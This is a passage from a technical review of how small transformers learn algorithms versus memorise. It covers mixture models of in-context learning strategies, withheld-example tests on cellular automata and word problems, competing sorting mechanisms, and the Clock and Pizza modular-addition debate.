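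Spreading attention makes sense for 2-Mem, because the network has to combine evidence from the whole sequence to recognise the chain. The second layer averages information about all the pairs into one summary, and a later part of the network uses the summary to choose the predictions. Gibson and colleagues tested this by activation patching. They took the summary from a sequence produced by one chain and put it into the network's run on a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's table. (The methods for tracing such circuits come in "Checking the mechanism inside the network".)

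These attention measures don't separate 1-Gen from 1-Mem, since the first layer spreads its attention widely in both. Telling those two apart requires looking at the network's predictions.

### Where the candidates become hard to separate

1-Gen and 1-Mem are hard to tell apart by their predictions when K is large. With hundreds of possible chains, single-state counts don't clearly identify the chain, so 1-Mem averages many tables and gives every state a probability near 10%. 1-Gen's predictions are also fairly even. A network early in training therefore has a small divergence from both, and the evidence for labeling it "1-Gen" is weaker than the evidence for the label "2-Gen" later on.

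Memorising and generalising also converge in principle as the number of training tasks grows, because a predictor that remembers enough tasks has in effect learned the distribution they came from. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, the memorising predictor approached ridge regression as tasks were added. They could still tell the two apart because their networks approached ridge regression with far fewer training tasks than the memorising predictor did.

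A more basic limit is that different circuits can produce the same predictions. Gibson and colleagues found that the summarising circuit behind 2-Mem can also generalise if the training chains are varied enough and the summary is large enough to hold the frequencies of all 100 possible pairs. They forced the second layer of a full Transformer to spread its attention evenly, which makes an induction head impossible. All four phases, including 2-Gen, still appeared once the network's internal vectors were about 100 numbers long.

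A match with 2-Gen identifies what the network computes, but it doesn't show that the network has an induction head. In Gibson and colleagues' standard networks, whose vectors had 64 numbers, the attention patterns show whether it has one. In a larger network, a researcher who had only the predictions would have to guess whether it has one.

### Modelling the network as a weighted mixture

Networks near the boundary between two phases match no single predictor well. Park and colleagues described each network as a weighted average of the four predictors, choosing the weights that best fit the network's probabilities. The fit was close everywhere, though slightly worse at the boundaries. Because a flexible mixture might fit almost anything, they also added four arbitrary predictors, such as one that always predicts state 0, and found that these received almost no weight.

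Park and colleagues had to fit new weights for every network at every point in training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed an equation that predicts the weights. They used one memorising predictor, M, and one generalising predictor, G, in each of three settings:

- drawing coloured balls from one of D urns and predicting the next colour
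- linear regression, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiment
- labelling a noisy copy of an item that appeared earlier in the input, either by recalling the item's label from training or by copying it from the input

The network's prediction is p × M + (1 − p) × G, and the weight p depends on the number of training steps, N:

log [p / (1 − p)] = γ N^(1 − α) × (G's loss − M's loss) − (M's complexity penalty − G's complexity penalty)

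Loss here means average error on the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and stored data and taking the size of the smallest resulting file. M is usually more complex because it must store every task. Of the three fitted numbers, γ scales the evidence from the data, α makes that evidence build up more slowly than the number of steps, and β is an exponent that sets how steeply the penalty rises with file size.

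Early in training, N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, M's lower loss counts for more and the network switches to memorising. M is more complex when there are more tasks, so the switch comes later. This trade-off resembles the one in Marty and colleagues' compression theory, where the simple rule was usually the shortcut, but here a bias towards simplicity favours the general algorithm because it is the simpler one.

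Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers on 80% of the combinations of training time and task number and kept the rest for testing. They repeated this for 72 versions of the three settings. For regression, the predictions explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs. For labelling, they agreed with the networks at a rate of 0.92, and for the urns, they had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' outputs. The equation also implies that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, as it did in the urn setting.

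These scores are impressive for three parameters, but they come only from tasks seen in training, where M and G often give similar answers and many different weights would fit well. A better test is whether p matches the network's relative distance from the two predictors, which takes their similarity into account:

relative distance = ½ + (distance from G − distance from M) / (2 × distance between G and M)

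This value is 0 for a network identical to G and 1 for a network identical to M. Its correlation with p was 0.98 or higher in every setting.

Relative distance can also mislead, because a network equally far from both predictors scores ½ even if it resembles neither. This happens very early in training, so Wurgaft and colleagues apply their equation only after a mixture of M and G fits reasonably well. They also had to multiply the size of G's code by five in three labelling conditions, because their complexity measure did not reflect how easily the networks memorised a few items.

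They used relative distance to dispute Raventós and colleagues' finding that, with enough training problems, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. In their regression networks with 256 or 512 problems, training reduced the distance to both predictors, but the distance to M fell faster. On their account, a network eventually memorises however many problems there are, as long as memorising has the lower loss. Gibson and colleagues' capacity limit implies that above some number of problems this never happens. Runs with 512 problems can't distinguish between these views, because 512 may be below the limit. Very long training runs with the number of problems well above the limit could distinguish between them.

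### What a mixture says about the mechanism

Suppose that, after the sequence A A B A A B A A B A, a network gives B a probability of 70%, halfway between 2-Gen's 50% and 2-Mem's 90%. The fitted weight on each algorithm is one half, but at least three mechanisms could produce that weight across a test set.

The network might run both algorithms on every sequence and average their outputs. It might instead switch between them, using the memorising algorithm on familiar sequences and the generalising one on the rest. Or it might have memorised only some of the chains. Gibson and colleagues found that this last case is common, occurring in networks trained on more than about 256 chains. They counted a chain as memorised if the network predicted its sequences better than 2-Gen does, by more than the chance variation in networks that had nothing to memorise.

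Fitting a single weight to the whole test set hides differences between individual chains and between familiar and new chains. Fitting a separate weight to each group would reveal them. A network that always averages should have roughly the same weight for every group, while one that has memorised half the chains should have weights near 1 for those and near 0 for the rest.

Park and colleagues found some evidence of this kind when they fitted the weights on training chains and used them to predict each network's error on new ones. The predicted error followed the rises and falls in the actual error well but was always slightly too high, so the networks leaned more towards generalising on new chains than on familiar ones. Park and colleagues suggest that the memorising circuit may develop on top of the generalising one and switch on mainly for familiar sequences. If so, "2-Mem for familiar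 chains and 2-Gen for the rest" would describe one mechanism, and the mixture would only summarise its behaviour.

Wurgaft and colleagues offer a good theory, mainly of what a learner tends to acquire. They do not specify how a network would carry out the weighting, and the same value of p is compatible with different circuits, so their equation can't be used to choose between these accounts.

Even a weight near 1 for 2-Mem doesn't show that the network has lost the ability to generalise. Park and colleagues asked whether the displaced circuit survives unused. They suggested disabling the memorising circuit to see whether generalisation returns, but did not know how to do this cleanly. Gibson and colleagues' attention measures partly answer the question. The induction head's attention pattern is largely absent in the 2-Mem phase, so the displaced circuit is probably not still running in full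 with its output ignored.

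## Withholding examples so that a rival explanation must fail

Comparing a network with several candidate algorithms shows which one it most resembles. To rule out one candidate, a researcher can instead withhold training examples that the candidate would then provably get wrong. If the trained network gets those examples right, it can't be using that candidate, but a wrong answer is inconclusive because the network might have failed for some other reason.

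*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) uses this design to argue against the claim that transformers can only interpolate, that is, answer a new case based on its similarity to training examples.

### A missing entry whose neighbours all mislead

Gray trained small transformers to predict a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by a fixed rule. In the main experiment, a cell's next value is the XOR of the cell and its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, so the rule is a table with eight entries. Gray hid the output of one entry by excluding the network's prediction for the cell from the training error wherever that pattern came up, at any position or time step.

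Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, whose output is 1. The other seven patterns differ from it in one, two or three cells.

| Cells that differ from 111 | Patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| 2 | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| 3 | 000 | 0 |

Changing any single cell changes the XOR, so the three patterns closest to 111 all have output 0, which is wrong for 111. A nearest-neighbour method therefore outputs 0 if it copies the output of the closest pattern or takes a vote among the closest three. A vote among the closest five also gives 0, by three to two, as does a vote among all seven, by four to three.

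Other methods count every pattern but give closer ones more weight. If patterns at distances 1, 2 and 3 have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, then

support for the right answer = −3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃

The support can't be positive if the weights never increase with distance, because 3w₂ is then at most 3w₁. For example, weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 give a support of −0.875. The same holds whichever of the eight patterns is hidden.

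With more than three bits, a vote whose weights fall with distance can still predict the hidden pattern correctly. In a four-bit XOR, ten patterns lie within two changes of the hidden one, and six of them have the right output, so an equal vote among those ten would succeed. Gray's general proof covers kernels whose weight shrinks by a constant factor r for each bit that differs, including the widely used Gaussian kernel, and mixtures of such kernels. For n bits, the net support for the right output under one of these kernels is (1 − r)ⁿ − 1, which is always negative. Separate proofs cover two standard regression methods with the Gaussian kernel, and decision trees that follow the majority in each branch.

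A rival explanation that doesn't depend on similarity also fails on the missing entry. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) found in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* that several kinds of network, including transformers, tend to fit incomplete data with the function of lowest degree, which multiplies as few inputs together as possible. If two bits are written as +1 and −1, their XOR is the product x₁x₂. When the training data omits (−1, −1), the function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits the other three entries without multiplying inputs together, but it gives −3 for the missing entry, where the right answer is +1. The lowest-degree fit to seven entries of a three-bit XOR also gives the wrong sign for the eighth.

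This tendency has exceptions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a transformer that learned to tell whether 20 bits were all 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so a lowest-degree function would ignore them. But when the only 0 was among those five, the transformer still answered correctly every time.

### How the missing entry leaves a trace

If nothing else in the training data depends on the missing entry, only the learner's inductive bias determines what the network does with it. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Making Transformers Logical* by omitting one of the four entries of a two-bit XOR. Standard transformers scored 100% on the entries they had seen and 0% on the missing one, with all five seeds. Transformers with an adjustable mask that steered attention towards the relevant bits scored 100% on both. The data were the same,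 so the change in inductive bias caused the improvement.

Gray's training data contain indirect evidence about the missing entry, because each row is the input for the next step. In this example, the hidden pattern is again 111, and the cells on either side of those shown start at 0.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting row | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After one step | 1 | 0 | hidden | 0 | 1 |
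| After two steps, if the hidden value is 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| After two steps, if the hidden value is 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |

The network receives no correction for cell 3 after the first step. But if it predicts 0 there and applies the rest of the rule correctly, it gets three cells wrong after the second step and is penalized for those errors.

Gray used an equation solver to check that this evidence is sufficient. A row of 101 cells has about 12.5 hidden outputs on average. One step gives no equations about them, so the solver could determine none. Two steps give about 31, and with these the solver determined all the hidden outputs in every row tested. The training set therefore distinguishes XOR from a rule that differs only in the missing entry, although the network still has to find the correct rule by gradient descent.

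### Which runs recovered the entry

The networks had two layers and usually predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as input to the next. In "soft" training, they passed on probabilities, so the training algorithm could trace a later error back to the hidden prediction that caused it. In "hard" training, they first rounded each prediction to 0 or 1, so the algorithm could only approximate this tracing. A third group predicted just one step.

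Gray tested four other rules, and the table below includes two of them. Rule 30 combines XOR with OR over three cells. Rule D combines XOR, OR and AND over five cells, which have 32 possible patterns.

| Rule | Hidden patterns | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 of 8 | Soft, 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 |
| XOR, six of the eight choices | 1 of 8 | Soft, 220 passes | 47 of 60 |
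| Rule D | 8 of 32 | Soft | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | Hard | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | One step only | 0 of 10 |
| Rule 30 | 1 of 8 | Soft | 41 of 80 |
| Rule 30 | 1 of 8 | Hard | 16 of 80 |

For the three-cell rules, a run succeeds if it gets at least 70% of the hidden outputs right. The 80 runs used ten seeds for each of the eight hidden patterns. After 50 passes on XOR, four of the ten seeds succeeded for 010 and four for 101, but none succeeded for the other six patterns. Gray then trained longer on those six only, so the figure of 47 out of 60 excludes 010 and 101. With longer training, all ten seeds succeeded for four of the six patterns, but only three succeeded for 000 and four for 111.

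Gray attributes some of these failures to networks that found a different rule consistent with the visible data. The solver's result seems to rule out such a rule only when the values are exactly 0 or 1. The networks passed on probabilities, so they could perhaps have used values in between.

The successes refute the claim that transformers can't recover such an entry, since a single successful network is enough to refute it. They support a weaker claim about the learner, because the result depended heavily on the seed, the length of training and the hidden pattern.

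The evidence that soft training matters comes mainly from Rule D, which the proof doesn't cover. One-step networks averaged 63% on its hidden patterns, about what they would have scored by always giving the most common hidden output. Hard training averaged 66% and soft training 97%. This is good evidence that the indirect signal helps, but soft training isn't always necessary. With Rule 30, hard training succeeded in 10 of 60 runs on patterns where a vote among the three nearest neighbours gives the wrong answer. Soft training on Rule D also depended on how many of the 32 patterns were hidden, succeeding in all ten runs with 14 hidden but in none with 16.

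### Rivals that survive the test

The XOR experiment rules out methods that measure similarity between three-cell patterns, but the network receives the whole row. When Gray gave other methods the whole starting row, a large random forest scored below 1% on hidden outputs and a nearest-neighbour method scored about 42%. The nearest-neighbour method still failed, but its score was close to chance, whereas the proof shows that similarity methods limited to three cells must fail systematically.

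The network could also build an internal representation in which similarity gives the right answer. Random forests given the internal values of successful networks, after both layers, predicted the hidden outputs with at least 94% accuracy. Gray replies that building such a representation already requires working out the answer. This is reasonable, but it means the result applies only to similarity between the inputs as given, not to every process that could be called interpolation.

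Gray's proof doesn't exclude a different kind of pattern matching that would get the missing entry right. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) defines pattern matching as replacing one part of an input with another that has given the same result in the same context. In the XOR table, 000 and 110 both give 0, so a learner might infer that 00 and 11 are interchangeable in the first two cells. It would then treat 111 like 001 and answer 1, which is correct. This inference rests on a single shared context, and Chang and colleagues found that networks learn much more slowly from so little evidence.

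Success also does not show that a network works out parity. It could store a table of eight outputs and use the later errors to fill in the missing one. Gray's proof that one transformer block can compute any three-cell rule uses such a table, with a separate unit for each of the eight patterns.

Gray also fitted a polynomial to the outputs of two networks that scored 100% and found the large interaction terms that XOR requires. But a polynomial with eight coefficients can match any outputs for eight patterns, so the fit only confirms which function the networks compute. Gray limits the claim to the function because different circuits could compute it (see "Checking the mechanism inside the network").

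### One operator pair out of 49

Gray's second benchmark asks whether a network can combine two familiar operations that it has never seen together. The input is five numbers from 0 to 63, called a, b, c, d and u. The first four satisfy

(a op₁ b) op₂ c = d

where each operator is one of seven, such as XOR, OR or a shift of the binary digits. The network has to name both operators and then apply them with u in place of c. Given 21, 6, 10, 27 and 4, for example, it should write that 21 XOR 6 is 19 and 19 OR 4 is 23, because XOR followed by OR is the only pair that turns the first three numbers into 27.

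Seven operators make 49 ordered pairs. Gray trained networks on 48 pairs and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every pair with three seeds each. Accuracy on the withheld pair averaged 42%, ranging from 9% to 73%, compared with 88% to 94% on the pairs used in training. Nearest-neighbour methods and a simple neural network scored 0% on every withheld pair, and kernel regression averaged 4%.

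For the four operator pairs that Gray studied more closely, accuracy fell considerably when the network had to name the operators without writing the intermediate calculations. For XOR followed by OR, it fell from 73% to 29%. Writing the calculations gives the network more to learn from, as extra time steps do in the cellular automaton.

To find out which inputs determine each operator, Gray took 200 examples of XOR followed by OR and replaced c and d with numbers that fit a different second operator. In the example above, changing 27 to 25 makes the second operator XOR. The network output the new operator 77% to 100% of the time, depending on the operator. When Gray instead replaced a and b, it still output the original second operator at least 94% of the time. Replacing u with a random number, which should affect neither operator, changed the network's answers at most 3% of the time. This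 is good evidence that the network identifies each operator from the numbers that carry information about it, and doesn't just output pairs that often occur together.

The benchmark gives much weaker evidence against recombining familiar parts. Gray tested a program that estimates each operator's table from the 48 familiar pairs and then tries every combination of two tables. The program scored at least 99% on all seven missing pairs for which Gray reports results, far better than the transformer. The design excludes methods that need to have seen the pair, but a method that learns the operators separately can still succeed.

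### More templates than a network can store

Researchers can also rule out memorisation by making the training problems too varied to store. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with computer-generated word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. The problem gives the facts in random order, and the solution works out one quantity per sentence. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so that large numbers don't add difficulty.

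The rival explanation is that the network stores solution templates, which are outlines of solutions without the particular numbers and names. Ye and colleagues estimate that problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion templates, and those with 21 have at least 90 trillion. Their standard network had about 100 million weights, far too few to store them all. It could not have seen them all during training either. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues followed the same recipe in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), training for 100,000 steps with 512 problems per step. That is about 51 million problems, less than 1% of the number of templates with 15 operations. The argument doesn't cover the shortest problems, which have few templates.

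Ye and colleagues also kept training and test templates apart. They computed a number from each template and used its remainder after division by 23 to assign the template to training or testing. In a further test, they trained on problems with at most 15 operations and tested on problems with 20 to 23, so the network could not have stored a complete template for any test problem.

The table compares their results with Puduppully and colleagues' reproduction. The last column is for a network that Puduppully and colleagues trained on solutions to unrelated problems, each followed by the right answer to the actual problem.

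| Operations | Original, every step valid | Reproduction, every step valid | Reproduction, right answer | Unrelated solutions, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| 20 | 92% | 77% | 83% | 17% |
| 23 | 77% | 40% | 58% | 17% |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%, because one zero in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. The reproduction is much less accurate on long problems than the original, and a second run of the same recipe gave the right answer 11 percentage points less often at 23 operations, so it is uncertain how well this learner handles longer problems. But even a score of 40% with every step valid is far more than a network that stored only complete templates could achieve.

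The longer problems also rule out an explanation that short problems can't, namely that the network finds the answer without relying on the content of its written steps. The network trained on unrelated solutions must have done this on the ordinary test set. Every solution it wrote belonged to another problem, yet it answered 82% of problems correctly, including nearly all of those with up to four operations. On long problems it did little better than always answering 0, so the normally trained network's success there is good evidence that useful written steps matter.

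Those steps can be wrong even when the final answer is right. In the reproduction, 32% of the right answers at 23 operations came with an invalid solution, compared with 0.5% at 15. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by counting a solution as correct only if every step was valid.

Withholding whole templates doesn't rule out pattern matching, the rival explanation described by Chang and colleagues, because a learner can still solve some new combinations by swapping smaller parts. They call the inputs a learner can solve this way the coverage of the training data, and a computer can list them before training begins. They trained networks on a task in which a first function combines two symbols and a second function combines the result with a third symbol. Accuracy on new combinations rose with the number of shared contexts but stayed at chance, about 2%, on inputs outside the coverage.

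This suggests testing only on inputs outside the coverage, which is stricter than using a new template. Success would rule out pattern matching as Chang and colleagues define it. It would not identify one general algorithm, because a network might exploit a property of a function, such as giving the same result when its inputs are swapped, or reuse an operation learned at another step. Their definition also requires inputs of a fixed length, so researchers can't apply it directly to word problems that vary in length. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) makes the related point that, in arithmetic without written steps, varied numbers and operations make memorisation less likely, but a network may still rely on shallow rules of thumb.

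*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tried Ye and colleagues' problems in a more realistic setting, mixing them into the training text of a general language model with about a billion weights. The model solved easy problems almost perfectly and about 40% of those needing five or six steps, although none of the test solutions appeared among the training problems. (Experiments that withhold particular facts or biases from large models come in "Designed fine-tuning of pretrained language models".)

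### Planning, or working towards the end of the chain

The network's solutions almost never contained an unnecessary step. If a problem defines X as 3 + 2, E as 3 + X and Y as X + 2, and asks for Y, the network computes X and Y but leaves out E. Ye and colleagues also infer from this that the network plans which quantities it needs before it starts writing.

Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training data are ambiguous about this. Every training question asks for the quantity at the end of the chain, which no other quantity depends on, so a network that computes what the question needs writes the same solution as one that always works towards the end of the chain. To tell the two apart, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a randomly chosen quantity, as Ye and colleagues had done.

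On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that included an unnecessary step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Across all the problems, 89% to 97% of the unnecessary quantities led to the original end of the chain, although only 18% to 28% of the quantities the network could have added did. This is strong evidence that the original question still influences what the network computes.

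Puduppully and colleagues conclude that short solutions are not evidence of planning. That is right for the standard test, where both accounts predict short solutions. But on the re-asked problems, a network that always worked towards the end of the chain would add unnecessary steps in most cases, and this network added them in fewer than 10% of the problems it answered correctly. The results fit a network that usually selects what the new question needs and sometimes continues towards the old question.

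## Different mechanisms learned from the same training data

A network that passes a test on withheld examples can't be using the mechanism that the test rules out, but another network trained on the same data might be. In Gray's cellular automaton experiments, the network recovered the missing entry with some seeds but not others. In the question task, some seeds led to the linear rule and others to the hierarchical rule. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar split and explains how the two groups of networks differ.

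### Two ways to sort 16 numbers

Each input was a list of 16 different whole numbers, drawn at random from 1 to some maximum such as 256, and the network had to output them from smallest to largest. The networks were two-layer Transformers, although one layer is enough for the task. They had no position encodings, because a network that relies on absolute positions can't handle lists longer than those in training. All the networks saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They sorted perfectly early in training, but the researchers kept training them until the loss was close to zero.

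Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained network and tested it again. Some networks still sorted every list, while others got almost every list wrong, and hardly any fell in between. The researchers call a network single-stage if it can sort without the second attention layer and two-stage if it can't. On lists longer than 16, the two-stage networks were almost perfect, but the single-stage networks failed.

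Suppose a network has just output 40 and must now output the next larger number in the list. In a single-stage network, the first attention layer spreads its attention over about four numbers just above 40, and later parts of the network seem to pick the right one. In a two-stage network, each attention layer concentrates on one or two numbers. The first layer mainly handles cases where the next number is close, and the second handles cases where it is farther away. After the second attention layer was removed, many two-stage networks still found the next number every time it was exactly one higher.

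The first layer also seems to set an upper limit on the second layer's search. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a particular larger number, the second layer usually attended most to a number between the current one and that larger one.

### Lists that training almost never produces

Longer lists are harder for single-stage networks because the numbers in them are closer together. If a list has K numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1) / (K + 1), and the chance that any particular gap is exactly 1 is K / N. With N = 256, this gives:

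| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

A training list of 16 numbers has 15 gaps between neighboring values when sorted, and on average about one of those gaps is 1. Isolated small gaps are therefore common in training, but lists made up entirely of them almost never occur. The chance that 16 random numbers are consecutive is about 2 in 10²³, and training used about 246 million lists. A perfect score on random lists therefore gives almost no information about how a network would sort a shuffled list of consecutive numbers, even though such a list is possible under the training distribution.

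Gatmiry and colleagues found that two-stage networks can sort lists of consecutive numbers but single-stage networks can't. These lists are a better test than long lists because they are the same length as the training lists and are unusual only in the small gaps between their numbers.

Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89% of the numbers right on a fully consecutive list, and those trained on lists of 64 got all of them right. These results show that single-stage networks can learn to sort crowded lists, and are good evidence that the ones that fail do so because crowded lists are rare in their training data.

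Giving each layer two attention heads (separate units that each choose what to attend to) had a similar effect. Single-stage networks with two heads also sorted long lists. So whether the second attention layer can be removed predicts how a network handles long lists only in some architectures.

### Steering the outcome, and what simplicity predicts

With numbers from 1 to 128 and starting weights at a scale of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. All 100 did when the scale in the second layer was raised to 0.013, and none did when the scale in the first layer was raised to 0.012 instead. The training distribution was the same throughout, so it did not determine which mechanism the networks learned.

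Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger starting weights gets larger early updates and so develops first. If the first layer solves the task before the second has learned anything useful, little error is left to train the second. The network's size matters too. With numbers up to 256, every network became two-stage when its internal vectors had 32 entries, and none did when they had 80.

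In sorting, the solution that uses fewer layers generalises worse, although researchers often assume that simpler solutions generalise better. The same architecture also learned both types of solution when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, but there the single-stage networks did better on long lists.

The explanation is again that some inputs become more common as lists grow. Two-stage networks for finding the minimum fail when many numbers are close to the smallest one, which happens more often in longer lists. Single-stage networks handle these lists better but do worse with repeated numbers, which this task allowed. Repeats may be difficult because every copy draws attention. To give the minimum more attention than n copies of the next smallest number combined, the network must score the minimum more than log n higher, which is about 2.3 for ten copies.

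The number of layers a solution uses is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will generalise. Other measures of simplicity, such as the code length that Wurgaft and colleagues used, might predict this better, but the sorting experiments did not test them.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The two kinds of sorting network give different answers on some lists. Researchers have found it much harder to agree on how networks do modular addition, because the proposed algorithms nearly always give the same answers.

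On the 59-hour dial that Zhong and colleagues used, the Clock and the Pizza both place the numbers a and b on a circle at angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number. But they score each possible answer c differently:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza's score doesn't depend on c, so both algorithms normally rank the answers in the same order. But the Pizza gives the right answer a lower score when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, for example, 2 + 3 and 11 + 6 both make 5. The Clock gives 5 a score of 1 for both sums, while the Pizza gives it 0.97 for 2 + 3 and 0.26 for 11 + 6.

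If a and b are exactly opposite, like 1 and 7, the Pizza gives every answer a score of zero, so the scores don't identify the correct one. Networks can work around this by using several circles with different values of k, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 33%, compared with 91% with three circles.

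Zhong and colleagues used the scores because the answers alone could not distinguish the algorithms. Their main measure, distance irrelevance, compares the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b to its variation over all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza, where the difference matters, and high for the Clock. It was 0.17 in a typical network with uniform attention, which gives both inputs equal weight, and 0.85 in one with ordinary attention. The researchers concluded that the first network used the Pizza and the second used the Clock. This seemed plausible because the Clock has to multiply its inputs, which ordinary attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values.

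Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues replied in 2025. They grouped the neurons that use the same k and examined the shape that each group's combined values form over all pairs of inputs. The Clock should produce a circle and the Pizza a filled disc. Both example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published produced discs.

They also proved a result that explains this. Suppose each neuron in a group adds a wave in a to a wave in b, as earlier work had found, and the group treats the two inputs alike. The group then forms a disc if the two waves are always aligned, and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, if they are not. It can't form the Clock's circle at this stage. Networks that receive a and b side by side, without adding them first, did form a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same kind of solution too, because a disc is a flattened torus.

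They give strong evidence that the published Clock is really a disc, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of attention lead to the same computation. They trained 703 networks with each kind of attention and found small but statistically clear differences in how the waves align. The difference was larger on another of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how the output responds to small changes in a and in b. A few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also responded directly to a + b, as a Clock requires.

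Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) still use distance irrelevance in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained networks on a 31-hour dial with many learning rules and found values above 0.97 for all the rules that generalised. This is good evidence against the Pizza, but it doesn't establish that the networks use the Clock. The networks receive the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks of that type form a torus and also have high values.

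### When two mechanisms count as the same

This dispute is partly about what the networks do and partly about which differences should count as differences in mechanism. One criterion is based only on which input features matter. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) defines two networks as mechanistically similar if both keep their accuracy when the same features are changed. By this definition, a classifier that relies on an object's shape differs from one that relies on the background, because changing the background reduces only the second classifier's accuracy.

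This criterion is useful for finding shortcuts but can miss large differences between mechanisms. The AND and OR rules from the two-cue example both depend on both cues, so changing either cue at random makes each rule less accurate. The rules therefore count as similar under this criterion, even though they give opposite answers whenever the cues disagree.

A stricter criterion requires the networks to use the same algorithm, but whether they do depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. McCracken and colleagues describe modular addition as a process of elimination in which each value of k narrows the answer to a set of possibilities and the network combines the sets. The Chinese Remainder Theorem works in a similar way. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The Clock, the Pizza and the torus all fit the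 description of a process of elimination, but they count as different algorithms if the description also specifies how the network combines the two inputs.

Networks can also look different because of how researchers describe them. Earlier work found that networks use a few values of k for modular addition but seem to use all of them for modular multiplication. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that this difference comes from how researchers order the numbers. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Listing the numbers by exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition.

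Networks that share a detailed algorithm can still differ in important ways. Sager and colleagues changed the learning rule so that every neuron in a layer received an equally strong training signal. This raised the number of neurons effectively in use from about 154 to 254 out of 256, but the researchers still found the same algorithm when they checked. The networks that used more neurons withstood random deletion of neurons better, while those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast. Someone who plans to prune or retrain a network would need to know how many neurons it effectively uses.

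*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) formally defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out their algorithms, Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the behaviour. They check whether a network's internal values are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. Their congruity score is 1 in that case and 0 if a network's own variant is always closer.

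One experiment applied the congruity test to six hand-built programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count duplicates. Networks that implemented the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Unlike a yes-or-no label, the score can therefore show that two mechanisms are partly alike.

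The test requires researchers to know which parts of a network are irrelevant, and several explanations may fit the same network (see "Checking the mechanism inside the network"). The criterion also depends on the level of detail, ranging from all correct networks being equivalent when the interpretation is just "gives the right answer" to almost none when it includes every weight. Researchers should therefore choose the level before comparing networks, based on what they want to predict. The two kinds of sorting network in the main experiment count as different for predicting performance on long lists, however similar they are internally.

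### Labelling seeds and searching for rare inputs

Accuracy on ordinary test lists would not have revealed the two kinds of sorting network, so researchers need to run a test that distinguishes the mechanisms on each trained network. Reporting the number of networks in each group is enough only if the groups are distinct. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained networks to pay out a sum of money by repeatedly choosing the largest coin that fits. Removing the second attention layer left some of these networks unaffected, made others useless, and had an intermediate effect on many. Labeling each network as one of two types would hide this range, so researchers should plot every seed's score.

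Networks with the same label can also differ. When the training lists had only four numbers, some two-stage networks sorted long lists much better than others, and none sorted the longest lists perfectly. The better ones tended to have a first layer that attended more to the input list when the next number was exactly one higher.

To find inputs that separate the mechanisms, a researcher can look for a property that is rare in training but will be common in use, such as small gaps between numbers, and build inputs that have much more of it. Lists that are random except for runs of consecutive numbers are also useful. Gatmiry and colleagues varied the length of these runs, which shows how much crowding a network can handle.

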